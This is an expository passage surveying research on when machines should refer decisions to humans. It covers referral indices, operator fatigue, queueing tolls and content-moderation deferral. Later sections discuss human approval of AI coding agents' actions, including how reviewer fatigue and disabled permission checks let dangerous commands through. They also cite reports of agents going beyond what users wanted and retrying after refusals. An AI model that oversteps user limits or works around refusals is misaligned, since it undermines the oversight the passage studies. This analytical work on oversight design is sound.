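The simulation data and code are in a public GitLab repository. Other researchers could use them to vary the sensors and the service cost separately, count the false alarms, and compare the regret model with an expected-value rule that has a higher penalty for missing an object.

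## When more referrals make the person less accurate

In Jiang and Wang's simulation, tiredness raises the service cost but never causes a mistake. A real operator with too much to do also gives worse answers, so each extra referral can lower the value of the others.

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) work out which items to refer when the person's accuracy depends on the task load m. Their method applies to any batch of independent yes-or-no decisions. In their experiments, the items are hostile or harmless objects on a radar screen, and the machine can refer any of them to an operator for a fresh decision.

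### The referral index

For each object, the machine estimates the chance h that it is hostile. In the experiments, the penalty is 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss. The average penalty is therefore 8(1 − h) for calling an object hostile and 12h for calling it harmless. The machine chooses the answer with the lower average penalty, a step the search robots lacked, so it calls an object hostile when h is above 0.4.

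The operator detects a share D of the hostile objects and raises a false alarm on a share F of the harmless ones. Both shares depend on m. The referral index is the machine's expected cost minus the person's:

index = min[8(1 − h), 12h] − [x + 8(1 − h)F + 12h(1 − D)].

For a perfect operator, D is 1 and F is 0, so the index is the machine's expected loss minus x. Referring items with a positive index is then the expected-value rule.

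The next table compares a light load, at which the operator detects 87% of hostile objects with 4.6% false alarms, with a heavy load, at which the illustrative rates are 70% and 15%. The service cost x is 0, as in the experiments. Kaza and colleagues did not make these calculations.

| Chance that the object is hostile | Machine's expected cost | Index at light load | Index at heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
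| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.72 |
| 0.15 | 1.80 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.64 | −2.56 |

Referral helps most for the object with a 0.4 chance of being hostile, because the machine's decision is least certain there. The object at 0.05 is worth referring to an operator with little to do, but an overloaded operator would raise so many false alarms that the machine should keep it. The range of h with a positive index shrinks from about 0.03–0.83 at the light load to 0.13–0.65 at the heavy one.

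No single increase in x can reproduce this effect, because the heavy load adds 1.32 to the person's expected cost on the object at 0.4 but only 0.89 on the object at 0.05.

An earlier paper, *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2021), shows that the index gives a simple rule in one case. The machine should refer the items whose h is closest to one half if both errors carry the same penalty, right answers carry none, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the operator makes the best use of what they see.

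The object at 0.9 stays with the machine because the operator misses 13% of hostile objects even at the light load. This result depends on the assumption that the operator doesn't know the machine's estimate and doesn't treat the referral as a clue. An operator who knew the estimate was 90% could combine it with their own observation and might do better than either the operator or the machine alone. Kaza and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that operators have little time and that the machine's reasoning may be hard to interpret.

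### Choosing how many items to refer

For a fixed m, the best choice is to refer the m items with the highest indices. Compared with letting the machine decide everything, each referral lowers the total expected cost by the item's index at load m. Once m is fixed, an item's index doesn't depend on which other items the operator receives, so referring the m items with the highest indices lowers the total the most.

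The allocator repeats this for every possible m and keeps the value that gives the largest reduction. For a batch of 30 items, it compares 31 totals instead of about a billion possible sets of referrals.

The second step is necessary because a positive index doesn't justify a referral by itself. Suppose the rates in the table apply, with a load of one item being light and a load of two heavy. Referring only the object at 0.4 saves 3.96. Referring the object at 0.15 as well lowers the total saving to 2.64 + 0.24 = 2.88. The second object has a positive index at both loads, but referring it reduces the saving from the first by 1.32. If the second object were also at 0.4, the operator should take both, because the total saving would be 2.64 + 2.64 = 5.28, even though each answer would be less accurate than if only one were referred.

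The method needs only D and F at each load, not an account of how the operator thinks. But it assumes that the operator is as accurate on objects that are difficult for the machine as on any others. If the same objects are difficult for both, the index overstates the benefit of referring them.

### The radar-screen experiments

Kaza and colleagues first measured how accuracy changes with load. Participants clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude and weapons, then followed a decision tree to label each object. Correctly following the tree detects 87% of hostile objects with 4.6% false alarms, which are the light-load rates in the example. Each participant did 24 two-minute rounds, six each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. Of the 28 people recruited, 18 gave valid data, and the other ten had finished less than 55% of their objects.

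Excluding those ten probably makes operators look more accurate under load than they would be in practice, since a long list reduces slow people's accuracy the most.

When time ran out, the system gave each unfinished object a random label. A simple model assumes that a person needs 12 seconds per object, so they finish ten properly in two minutes and the rest are labeled at random. Its predictions came within 0.1 of the measured rates. At a load of 15 objects, it predicts about 75% detection and 20% false alarms.

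Much of the measured decline may therefore come from the random labels, and a different design could avoid it. In the second experiment, the machine detected 81% of hostile objects with 18% false alarms. If the machine labeled the unfinished objects, the same model would give about 85% detection and 9% false alarms at a load of 15, assuming the machine's average accuracy holds for those objects. A long list would then do little harm if the operator started with the highest indices.

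The second experiment compared referral by the index with "blind" referral. The blind method also uses data on how accuracy changes with load to choose the best constant m, but it picks the objects at random. Fifteen new people took part, and 14 gave valid data. Each worked through 12 batches of 30 objects under each method, in random order. The blind method always sent 7 objects, while the index rarely sent more than 9.

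Referral by the index cost less, with a t-statistic of 25.61 on 13 degrees of freedom. The average saving was therefore almost seven times the standard deviation of the participants' individual savings, which means the saving was very consistent across people but doesn't show how large it was. Kaza and colleagues also report a "worst-case" test with a t-statistic of 4.99. As they describe it, the test adds a standard deviation to the cost of blind referral and subtracts one from the cost of informed referral. This widens the gap in favour of their method, when a worst-case test should narrow it.

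The experiment provides strong evidence that an allocator should look at the items before choosing among them. It doesn't test whether the index beats a simpler informed rule, such as referring the seven objects the machine is least sure about. It also barely tests how the method handles overload, because both methods usually sent fewer objects than a person could finish in two minutes.

In simulations of 25 settings with batches of 20 items, the index reduced cost by at least 15% compared with blind referral in every setting. An informed method that kept m the same for every batch did almost as well as the index. The best m varied little in these simulations, and Kaza and colleagues expect a wider gap where it varies a lot. They suggest a constant load where frequent changes would cause stress.

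### Fatigue over a working session

The radar participants could rest between rounds, so the experiments tested the effect of time pressure but not of fatigue that builds up over hours. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FALCON, which models the person's accuracy as depending on how many items they have handled since the session began. Accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum.

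With one of the paper's parameter sets and a session of 100 items, the person's accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after five referrals. It then falls to about 85% after 38 referrals and 73% after 60.

Items arrive one at a time, and the allocator must assign each before seeing the next. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice changes the situation for later ones. Here, the situation is the current image and the number of items the person has already handled. A program learns by trial and error to get as many right answers as possible while keeping the number of referrals between two limits. During training, a penalty grows whenever referrals fall outside those limits.

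In tests on everyday photographs, colon tissue, bone images and pictures that evoke emotions, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best of four earlier methods. These figures average accuracy over every possible split of the work between person and machine. On the photographs, when each method was trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern, the lead was 0.8 points for a person who hardly tired, 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for rapid fatigue.

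The simulation leaves little room for FALCON to gain by using the person while they are fresh, although this pattern suggests that it does. No item is harder than another for the simulated person, and items that the machine handles neither tire nor rest them. Their expected number of right answers therefore depends only on how many items they handle, so it is the same for every method that refers the same number of items per session. FALCON's lead must come mostly from leaving the machine with items it gets right, or from keeping the number of referrals steadier between sessions. Perhaps the rival methods have trouble learning which items to refer when the person's accuracy keeps changing.

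By the same reasoning, if all errors are equally serious, an extra item should go to the person only if the machine's p is below the accuracy the person will have at the end of the work. Zhang and colleagues do not state this rule. Suppose the person will handle 60 items and the allocator considers adding one more at the start. The person, still fresh, would be 90% accurate on it, but every later referral would move one step further along the fatigue curve. The net effect is one more answer at the person's final accuracy, about 73%, so p must be below 0.73 for the referral to help.

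Timing would matter if fatigue reduced accuracy more on hard items, or if the person recovered during breaks. FALCON includes neither effect, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some items tire people more than others. They also tested a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again outperformed the methods it was compared with. The curve comes from real radiologists, but the simulation still generated every human answer, and the images were of colon tissue, not mammograms.

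### Fixed limits on workload

A simpler way to prevent overload is to cap each person's workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) does this for a team of fraud analysts with a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance that a bank account application is fraudulent, and a second estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns the whole batch of applications at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions, giving more weight to more serious errors and keeping each analyst within their limit.

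When one analyst is better than everyone else, an allocator that considers each case separately would send that analyst every case. If the analyst's caseload is limited, they should get the cases on which their advantage over the others is greatest, which requires assigning the whole batch together. If there is only one analyst, this becomes the first step of Kaza and colleagues' method, with m fixed and accuracy unaffected by load.

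The second model can learn from ordinary records, in which only one analyst judged each past case. Many earlier methods needed every analyst's answer on every case, data that companies rarely have.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts in six scenarios that differed in the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two errors. In the central cost setting, accepting a fraudulent application cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one. DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In five scenarios, it did significantly better than a method that sent each case to the highest-scoring analyst who still had capacity. In the sixth, that comparison was inconclusive, and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

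In the two scenarios where missed fraud was most costly relative to false alarms, the second model ranked the analysts' right and wrong decisions worse than chance. DeCCaF still clearly beat the rival in one of them. Alves and colleagues note that a method can still gain in such scenarios by choosing well which cases to leave to the machine.

The experiments don't show how many cases people should handle. Alves and colleagues divided the alerts about equally among nine analysts and the machine, so people handled roughly 90% of them in every scenario. The analysts were also just as accurate on their last case as on their first. Capping each analyst's cases this way assumes that accuracy doesn't fall before the cap and that the analyst can't take any cases beyond it. If accuracy falls gradually as people take more cases, the best cap depends on which cases are in the batch.

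Assigning cases by skill can also make good analysts look bad. If the best analyst receives the hardest cases, their error rate rises and a manager may think their work has got worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally sending every analyst some random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and reveal changes in accuracy that the allocator's model had missed.

### Approval gates for software agents

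The same question applies to software agents that ask permission before running commands. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A program scored the risk of each action and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, their chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that went ahead, either because the program let them through or because the reviewer missed them.

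| Reviews before accuracy falls | Escalation rate with least harm | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the program escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, asking about every action is therefore less safe than asking about two thirds of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to any person's behaviour, and acknowledges that the best rate is below 100% because of that assumption.

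The harm from extra referrals also depends on the order of review. A tired reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, and nobody catches the ones the program lets through, so escalating a dangerous action never makes that action more likely to go ahead. Extra referrals do harm when safe actions tire the reviewer before dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer could see all the actions together and start with the riskiest, extra reviews at the end would do no harm. But an agent usually needs an answer before it can continue, so its user can seldom work this way.

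The rates of 64% and 72% are not targets for real agents. Two thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous or need approval, because the set was designed to include many difficult cases. In ordinary use, most requests are routine, and a program that escalated 64% of them would make the reviewer spend nearly all their attention on safe commands. Turan also counts only the harm that gets through, not the time the user spends on reviews.

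People may not even agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Language models in assigned roles are a weak substitute for people, but the spread in their labels suggests that an allocator could be right by one user's standards and wrong by another's.

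### How people respond to agents' requests

The share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped fell from about 17% to 5%, which is the closest thing to a measured fatigue curve for this task. Even the fresh testers did slightly worse than Turan's reviewer did when most tired.

Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve requests quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

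At these rates, most prompts are worth very little. Suppose one command in 200 is dangerous and each prompt takes one unit of the user's attention. If the user has a 17% chance of catching a dangerous command, prompting is worthwhile only if such a command would do damage equivalent to at least 1,200 units of attention. With a 5% chance, the threshold rises to 4,000 units.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same planted commands. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, or about 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through, or about 5%. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people did worse on the commands the check missed, where their help was most needed. Kaza and colleagues' index would overstate the value of referring those commands, because it assumes that the person's accuracy does not depend on the machine's observation.

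The check is less reliable on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, while blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. This rule keeps referrals low, but it depends on how many actions the check has blocked, not on how likely the user is to judge the current one correctly. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

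People caught far more bad requests in two other settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a randomised experiment in which some participants reviewed actions as they came up. Each of them saw seven actions that went too far, and together they approved 40.3% of these and stopped the rest. In an online game about approving agents' commands, players missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

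One explanation is that people look harder when they expect to find something wrong. Players of such a game expect threats, and participants who see several suspicious requests may become more careful. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The commands and participants also differed, so these studies can't isolate the effect of expectation. If that effect is real, sending a person fewer routine items would improve their accuracy in a way that Kaza and colleagues' D and F don't capture, because these depend only on the number of items, not on how many are dangerous.

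Users also appear to treat larger decisions differently. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans may give users more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, among its first 94 valid participants, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action. When their rules referred an overreaching action to them, the rule writers approved it 66.8% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40.3%, because it covers only the actions that the rules referred.

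Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Incident reports can't show how often either practice leads to harm, since nobody reports sessions where nothing went wrong.

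An allocator that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work instead of growing trust. A program that treated each approval as evidence that a type of command was safe would stop asking about the commands that users had stopped reading. Refusals can also be hard to interpret. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. A refusal may therefore lead to more requests, so the number a person must handle depends partly on their own answers.

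## When items keep arriving and the queue sets the cost

Jiang and Wang fix the cost of each place in line in advance. When requests keep arriving, the length of the line depends on how many items the allocator refers, so the referral rule depends on a service cost that it also affects.

Suppose one reviewer handles 10 items an hour on average, items arrive at random, and the length of a review also varies at random. If a is the number of arrivals per hour and µ is the number of items the reviewer can handle per hour, the standard formula for the mean wait before a review starts is

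a / (µ(µ − a)) hours.

The mean wait is 24 minutes at 8 arrivals an hour, 54 minutes at 9 and 114 minutes at 9.5. At 10 or more, the line keeps growing and the wait has no stable average. Items wait even when the reviewer has time to spare overall, because arrivals bunch together and the reviewer can't use a quiet period to work on items that haven't arrived yet.

Going from 8 to 9 arrivals an hour adds one item an hour, which waits 54 minutes. It also makes each of the other 8 items wait 30 minutes longer, for a total of four hours. Most of the added waiting therefore falls on the other items.

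### How the referral rule and the service cost determine each other

Suppose a machine settles 20 items an hour, an error causes a loss of L = 30, and p is spread evenly between 0.67 and 1. The reviewer's help is then worth between 0 and 10 per item. Each item loses 12 per hour until it has an answer, and using the reviewer's time causes no other loss.

If the allocator refers 8 items an hour, an item takes 30 minutes on average from request to answer, including a 6-minute review. Those 30 minutes make the service cost x equal to 6. At that cost, the expected-value rule refers only the items on which help is worth more than 6, and 8 such items arrive each hour. No other referral rate is consistent with the cost it produces, because more referrals raise the cost and a higher cost reduces referrals.

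An allocator may not find this balance by itself. Suppose it refers 9.5 items an hour. Once the line has settled, an answer takes two hours and x is 24, which is more than help is worth on any item, so the allocator stops referring. The line empties, and x falls to 1.2, the cost of the review time alone. The allocator then refers 17.6 items an hour, far more than the reviewer can handle. An allocator that reacts fully to each measured delay will swing between sending too much and sending nothing, while one that adjusts its estimate of x gradually can settle at an x near 6.

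### Why robots that decide alone ask too often

The balance at 8 referrals an hour is also a poor result. The reviewer's help is worth 64 per hour and the waiting costs 48, for a net gain of 16. With only the 6 most valuable referrals an hour, the help is worth 51 and the waiting costs 18, for a net gain of 33. The expected-value rule sends the reviewer too many items because x leaves out the delay each item causes for others.

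Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, proved a similar result for customers who can see the line. Each customer gets the same reward from service and loses the same amount per minute in the system. On arrival, a customer either joins the line or leaves for good. Customers who weigh only their own reward against their own wait will join a line that is already too long for the good of the group.

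The same reasoning applies to search robots that each decide alone whether to ask the operator. Suppose help is worth 9 to every robot, because p = 0.7 for each, and a stopped robot loses 9 per hour. The operator takes 6 minutes per request on average, so a robot expects to lose 0.9 for each place in line. A robot that would be tenth, counting the request the operator is working on, expects to lose 9 while stopped and gain 9 from the help. Naor assumes that customers join when the loss equals the gain, so the line can reach ten.

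If the robots make 10 requests an hour, which is the most the operator can handle, the best limit in Naor's table is four. His formulas give the following hourly results.

| | Limit of ten | Limit of four |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the operator answers | 9.1 | 8 |
| Average number of robots in the line | 5 | 2 |
| Value of the help | 81.8 | 72 |
| Cost of waiting | 45 | 18 |
| Net gain | 36.8 | 54 |

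The shorter line leaves the operator idle more often but still gives the team almost 50% more than the longer one does. The tenth robot gains nothing by joining, and the robots that arrive after it either wait longer or find the line full.

Regret theory can make this worse. Under the squared regret function used earlier, a robot with p = 0.7 accepts a cost of up to 11.9 for help, so it would join the queue in thirteenth place. If the robots apply that rule to their average wait, the team's net gain falls to about 25.

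Naor's result requires that gains and losses add up to a common total and that customers be free to go without service. A search team meets both conditions because every robot works for the team and can go without service by keeping its own answer.

### Tolls and central limits

Naor's two remedies are to limit the length of the line administratively or to charge a toll for joining it. For robots, a toll is a number that each one adds to its service cost before deciding. With a toll of 5 in this example, a robot that would be fourth joins because 3.6 + 5 is less than 9, while a robot that would be fifth keeps its own answer because 4.5 + 5 is more than 9. The toll changes the decisions but isn't a cost to the team, so it doesn't count in the net gain.

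A selfish robot's limit depends only on its reward, its waiting cost and the operator's speed, while the best limit also depends on how many other requests are coming.

| Requests per hour | Limit if each robot decides alone | Best limit | Toll that produces the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 4.5 to 5.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 6.3 to 7.2 |

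Someone therefore has to update the toll or the limit as the number of requests changes. Naor showed that an agency that sets the toll to maximize its own revenue tends to charge too much. At 10 requests an hour, an outside firm selling the operator's time would set a toll of 7.2 and cut the line to two.

Naor assumes that all customers are alike. *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) notes that, under this assumption, a planner who keeps the line at the best length can remove either the new arrival or someone already waiting. The choice matters for robots because they differ in p. A simple limit turns away whichever robot arrives when the line is full, even if its answer is the least reliable. A toll does better because it first discourages the robots that need help least. A central allocator can also drop a waiting request when a more valuable one arrives.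 According to *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (2025), Knudsen extended Naor's basic result in 1972 to queues with several servers and nonlinear waiting costs.

The program at Jiang and Wang's station is already a central allocator, but it bases its decisions only on current requests. A toll or a limit also protects future requests.

### Admitting posts according to congestion

Online platforms face this problem with many kinds of items at once. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), an earlier version of *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, proposes a method that determines the cost of congestion from the queue itself, without forecasting arrivals.

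A classifier decides whether to leave each new post up or take it down, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. The method then calculates the loss that an immediate review could avoid. If the classifier leaves the post up, this loss is the expected harm per period multiplied by the number of periods people will see the post. If the classifier takes the post down, the loss is the expected loss from removing something harmless over the same time.

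This loss replaces (1 − p)L, and it can differ widely between posts with the same p. Ranking posts by this loss can also give a different order from ranking them by average harm, as platforms commonly do. Suppose one post is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good per period, and another has a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm and a 90% chance of doing 4 units of good. On average, the first is on the borderline between removing and leaving up, and the second is clearly worth leaving up. But a review avoids an expected loss of 0.5 per period on the first and 2 on the second.

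The method sends the post to review if

avoidable loss ≥ √(K × T) × number of posts of the same type waiting,

where K is the number of types and T is the longest time, in periods, for which any post stays visible. The right-hand side is the service cost x. With four types and a longest lifetime of 2,500 periods, each waiting post of the same type adds 100 to x. A post with an avoidable loss of 500 joins if five or fewer are waiting, and one with an avoidable loss of 125 joins only if there is at most one. When no post of its type is waiting, x is zero and any post can join.

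When a reviewer is free, the method multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, then assigns the oldest post of the type with the highest product. If four text posts and six videos are waiting and reviewers handle text twice as fast, the products are 8 and 6, so the reviewer gets a text post. Unlike the cµ rule, this step does not use waiting costs directly. They still affect the choice because the admission rule lets more posts build up in the types where a review avoids a larger loss.

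With thousands of types, there would rarely be another post of the same type waiting, so the method would let too many posts into review. Lykouris and Weng therefore group types that take about the same time to review and count all the waiting posts in each group.

### What the guarantee means

Lykouris and Weng compare the method with an ideal system that has the same number of reviewers but reviews every post it admits without delay. They call the difference in average loss "regret", which here is unrelated to regret theory.

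A simple case shows why two obvious policies fail. One post arrives in each period, and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. Suppose each post stays visible for 10,000 periods and causes an avoidable loss of 1 per period. The ideal system reviews half the posts immediately and loses 5,000 per period on the rest. An AI-only policy reviews nothing and loses 10,000 per period.

A human-only policy sends every post to review. The queue grows by one post every two periods, and eventually every post waits longer than its lifetime. From then on, the reviewer reviews only posts that people no longer see, so the loss also approaches 10,000.

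Under the congestion rule, posts can join the queue while no more than 100 are waiting. The queue stays close to that length, and a post that joins waits about 200 periods, or 2% of its lifetime. The total loss is about 5,100, only 100 more than in the ideal system.

In the simple case, this gap grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime under the AI-only policy. Lykouris and Weng prove that, in general, their method's gap grows no faster than the square root of the longest lifetime. If lifetimes become 100 times as long, the AI-only gap becomes 100 times as large, while the bound on the method's gap becomes about 10 times as large. No deterministic policy can improve on the square root in every setting. But the guarantee is of little use for posts that people see for only a few periods, and it weakens if the ideal system is allowed to save up reviewer time across long swings in arrivals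 or staffing.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers switched between nine and two. The method stayed close to the ideal system, while five policies that did not account for the length of the line did much worse. One of these policies was given the arrival rates and the staffing and adjusted its admissions to both. In this setting it admitted, on average, exactly as many posts as the reviewers could handle, which left no slack for random bunching. The simulated reviewers never made a mistake, and the method was given the likely harm of each type of post.

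### Reviews that also teach the classifier

In practice, a platform learns how harmful a type of post is from its reviewers' decisions. If it never sends a type to review, it never finds out whether the classifier handles that type correctly.

Lykouris and Weng show that a common remedy in machine learning, being optimistic about options with little data, can fail. Here, optimism means assuming that a review would avoid as large a loss as the data allow. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the classifier starts with no data on videos and leaves them up. Text posts stay visible for longer, so more of them can join the line for review. The line for text is always longer than the line for videos, and reviewers always choose text. In the simulation, the optimistic method left every video up and reviewed none of them in 100,000 periods.

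Correcting a video prevents harm only from that video, but once a few reviews have shown that most videos are harmful, the classifier can take videos down by default. If a wrong decision causes a loss of 1 per period, this default lowers the expected loss on every later video from 0.95 to 0.05 per period. The expected-value rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only a review's effect on the item reviewed.

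Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for types of posts the classifier might be getting wrong. Reviewers check this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time, so learning can't use up all their time. With this change, the simulated classifier soon learned to remove videos. The method assumes that reviewers are always right and that the harmfulness of each type stays the same. Reviewers' mistakes would teach the classifier the wrong default, and a type that changed later might need new reviews after the method had stopped scheduling them.

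### Operators whose speed depends on recent work

The waiting-time formula assumes that a person works at the same average speed all day, but heavy load can make people slower as well as less accurate. An allocator may then get more done by holding items back.

Suppose an operator takes 6 minutes per item when rested and 10 minutes when working without a break. Working continuously, the operator finishes 6 items an hour. If a 2-minute pause after each item keeps the operator at full speed, the operator finishes 7.5 an hour. When 7 items arrive each hour, the queue grows without limit if the operator works continuously but stays under control if the operator takes the pauses.

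Ketan Savla and Emilio Frazzoli studied this kind of task-release control in 2010. In their model, service time depends on how busy the operator has recently been and is shortest at a moderate level of activity. They proved that a threshold rule, under which the allocator releases the next task only when recent activity is below a set level, keeps the line stable at the highest arrival rate that any release rule could sustain. The proof assumes identical tasks arriving at regular intervals, so it does not cover the random bunching that causes the long waits in the earlier example.

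An allocator can also vary how carefully the person works. Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, give the example of airport staff who can scan a bag normally or in detail. A thorough check is worth more, but it takes longer and tires the operator faster. Their allocator uses the length of the line and the operator's mental state to recommend a normal check, a thorough check, a rest, or skipping the item. The operator is fastest in an intermediate state, following the Yerkes–Dodson law, a finding in psychology that people perform best when neither bored nor under too much stress.

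A thorough check makes everything already in the line wait longer, and more items arrive in the meantime. Suppose a normal check takes 4 minutes, and a thorough one takes 10 and is worth 30 more units of value. Each item loses 1 unit per minute in the line, and six items arrive each hour. During the extra 6 minutes, each item already in the line loses 6 units, and new arrivals add a total loss of about 4. Counting only these immediate losses, the operator should check thoroughly when the line has up to four items and normally otherwise. Gupta and Srivastava's full calculation also includes the later effects of a thorough check, which leaves a longer line and a more tired operator.

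They compute the best policy for sample parameters and find that thorough work is not always best. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the policy has simple thresholds, so the recommendation for each mental state changes only at certain queue lengths. Without those conditions, the system might tell the operator to switch back and forth, and the operator might stop trusting it. The analysis assumes that the allocator always knows the operator's mental state, perhaps from brain-wave or eye-tracking equipment, and that the operator follows every recommendation. The results concern a mathematical model of an operator and don't show that real operators would work better under this policy.

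### Staffing the oversight of software agents

In 2026, several authors applied these ideas to people who approve the actions of software agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one possible failure.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a way to calculate whether a review team is large enough. SARC is a design for software that enforces rules while an agent runs. Some rules block an action outright, and others suspend it until a person decides. In one example, an agent can't place an order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves it, and the software denies the order if no decision arrives within 600 seconds.

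Besanson calculates the mean wait as

P / (cµ − a),

where c is the number of reviewers and P is the probability that a request has to wait at all, which comes from the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. With one reviewer, P is a/µ and the result is the same as in the opening example. Besanson compares the wait with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without mounting costs. If the wait is longer, the organisation must add reviewers, change the rule that triggers reviews, or block the action. Under this approach, nobody can set the rule for asking a person without also deciding how many people will answer.

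When 8 requests an hour reach the reviewer who can handle 10, the formula gives a mean wait of 24 minutes. Adding a second reviewer cuts the wait to about 1 minute but leaves each of them idle 60% of the time.

However, a short mean wait doesn't ensure that decisions arrive on time. In the purchasing example, two reviewers keep the mean wait far below the 10-minute limit. But the review itself takes time, and both waits and reviews vary, so under the formula's assumptions, about a quarter of requests would still have no decision after 10 minutes. The software would deny them, including orders a manager would have approved. A team that wants few automatic denials needs to base staffing on the share of late decisions instead of the average wait.

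Besanson also argues that an overloaded team can gain more from an agent that halves its requests by planning around the rules than from extra reviewers. But by the formula, a single reviewer who receives 9.5 requests an hour gains more from a second reviewer, who cuts the mean wait from 114 minutes to less than 2, than from halving the requests, which cuts it to about 5. The argument can hold for a large team that would otherwise add only one or two people, and fewer requests also save wages.

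The formula is well established, but its assumptions may not suit software agents. It treats requests as independent, whereas one faulty update could make many agents ask for help at once. Refusals can also lead to new requests. Both effects would make real waits longer than the formula predicts. Besanson's main reported results come from a synthetic purchasing task and concern broken rules. SARC allowed no violations of its strict rules when it could check them exactly, which supports the design for enforcing rules but is not evidence that the staffing formula predicts how long people take to respond to agents.

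*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies a machine whose reliability also changes over time. In its mathematical model, the allocator lowers the threshold for referral while the machine is getting worse, and the line temporarily lengthens to absorb the extra risk. Past a certain limit, no policy can meet the safety standard without an endlessly growing line. For example, suppose a company requires a person to check every item with p below 0.9, and a change in the incoming items raises the number below 0.9 from 8 to 11 an hour. One reviewer who can handle 10 an hour can't meet that requirement, whatever order the items are checked in, and a higher toll would only determine which items go unchecked.

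## Sharing one operator's attention among several robots

In the regret-based queue, a robot's p and L stay the same however long it waits. In many real fleets, a robot keeps moving while the operator is busy elsewhere, and it may finish its task, get stuck, or drive into a place that is harder to leave. So which robot the operator helps now affects how much help each robot will need later.

### How many robots one person can run

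Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, assume that a robot becomes less effective the longer its operator ignores it. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time). The number of robots that would fill the operator's time, called the fan-out, is the inverse of that share:

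fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time.

A robot that runs alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so one operator could handle five such robots.

A longer neglect time doesn't always help. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also does less work. A robot that can follow elaborate instructions may run alone for longer, but the operator needs longer to write them.

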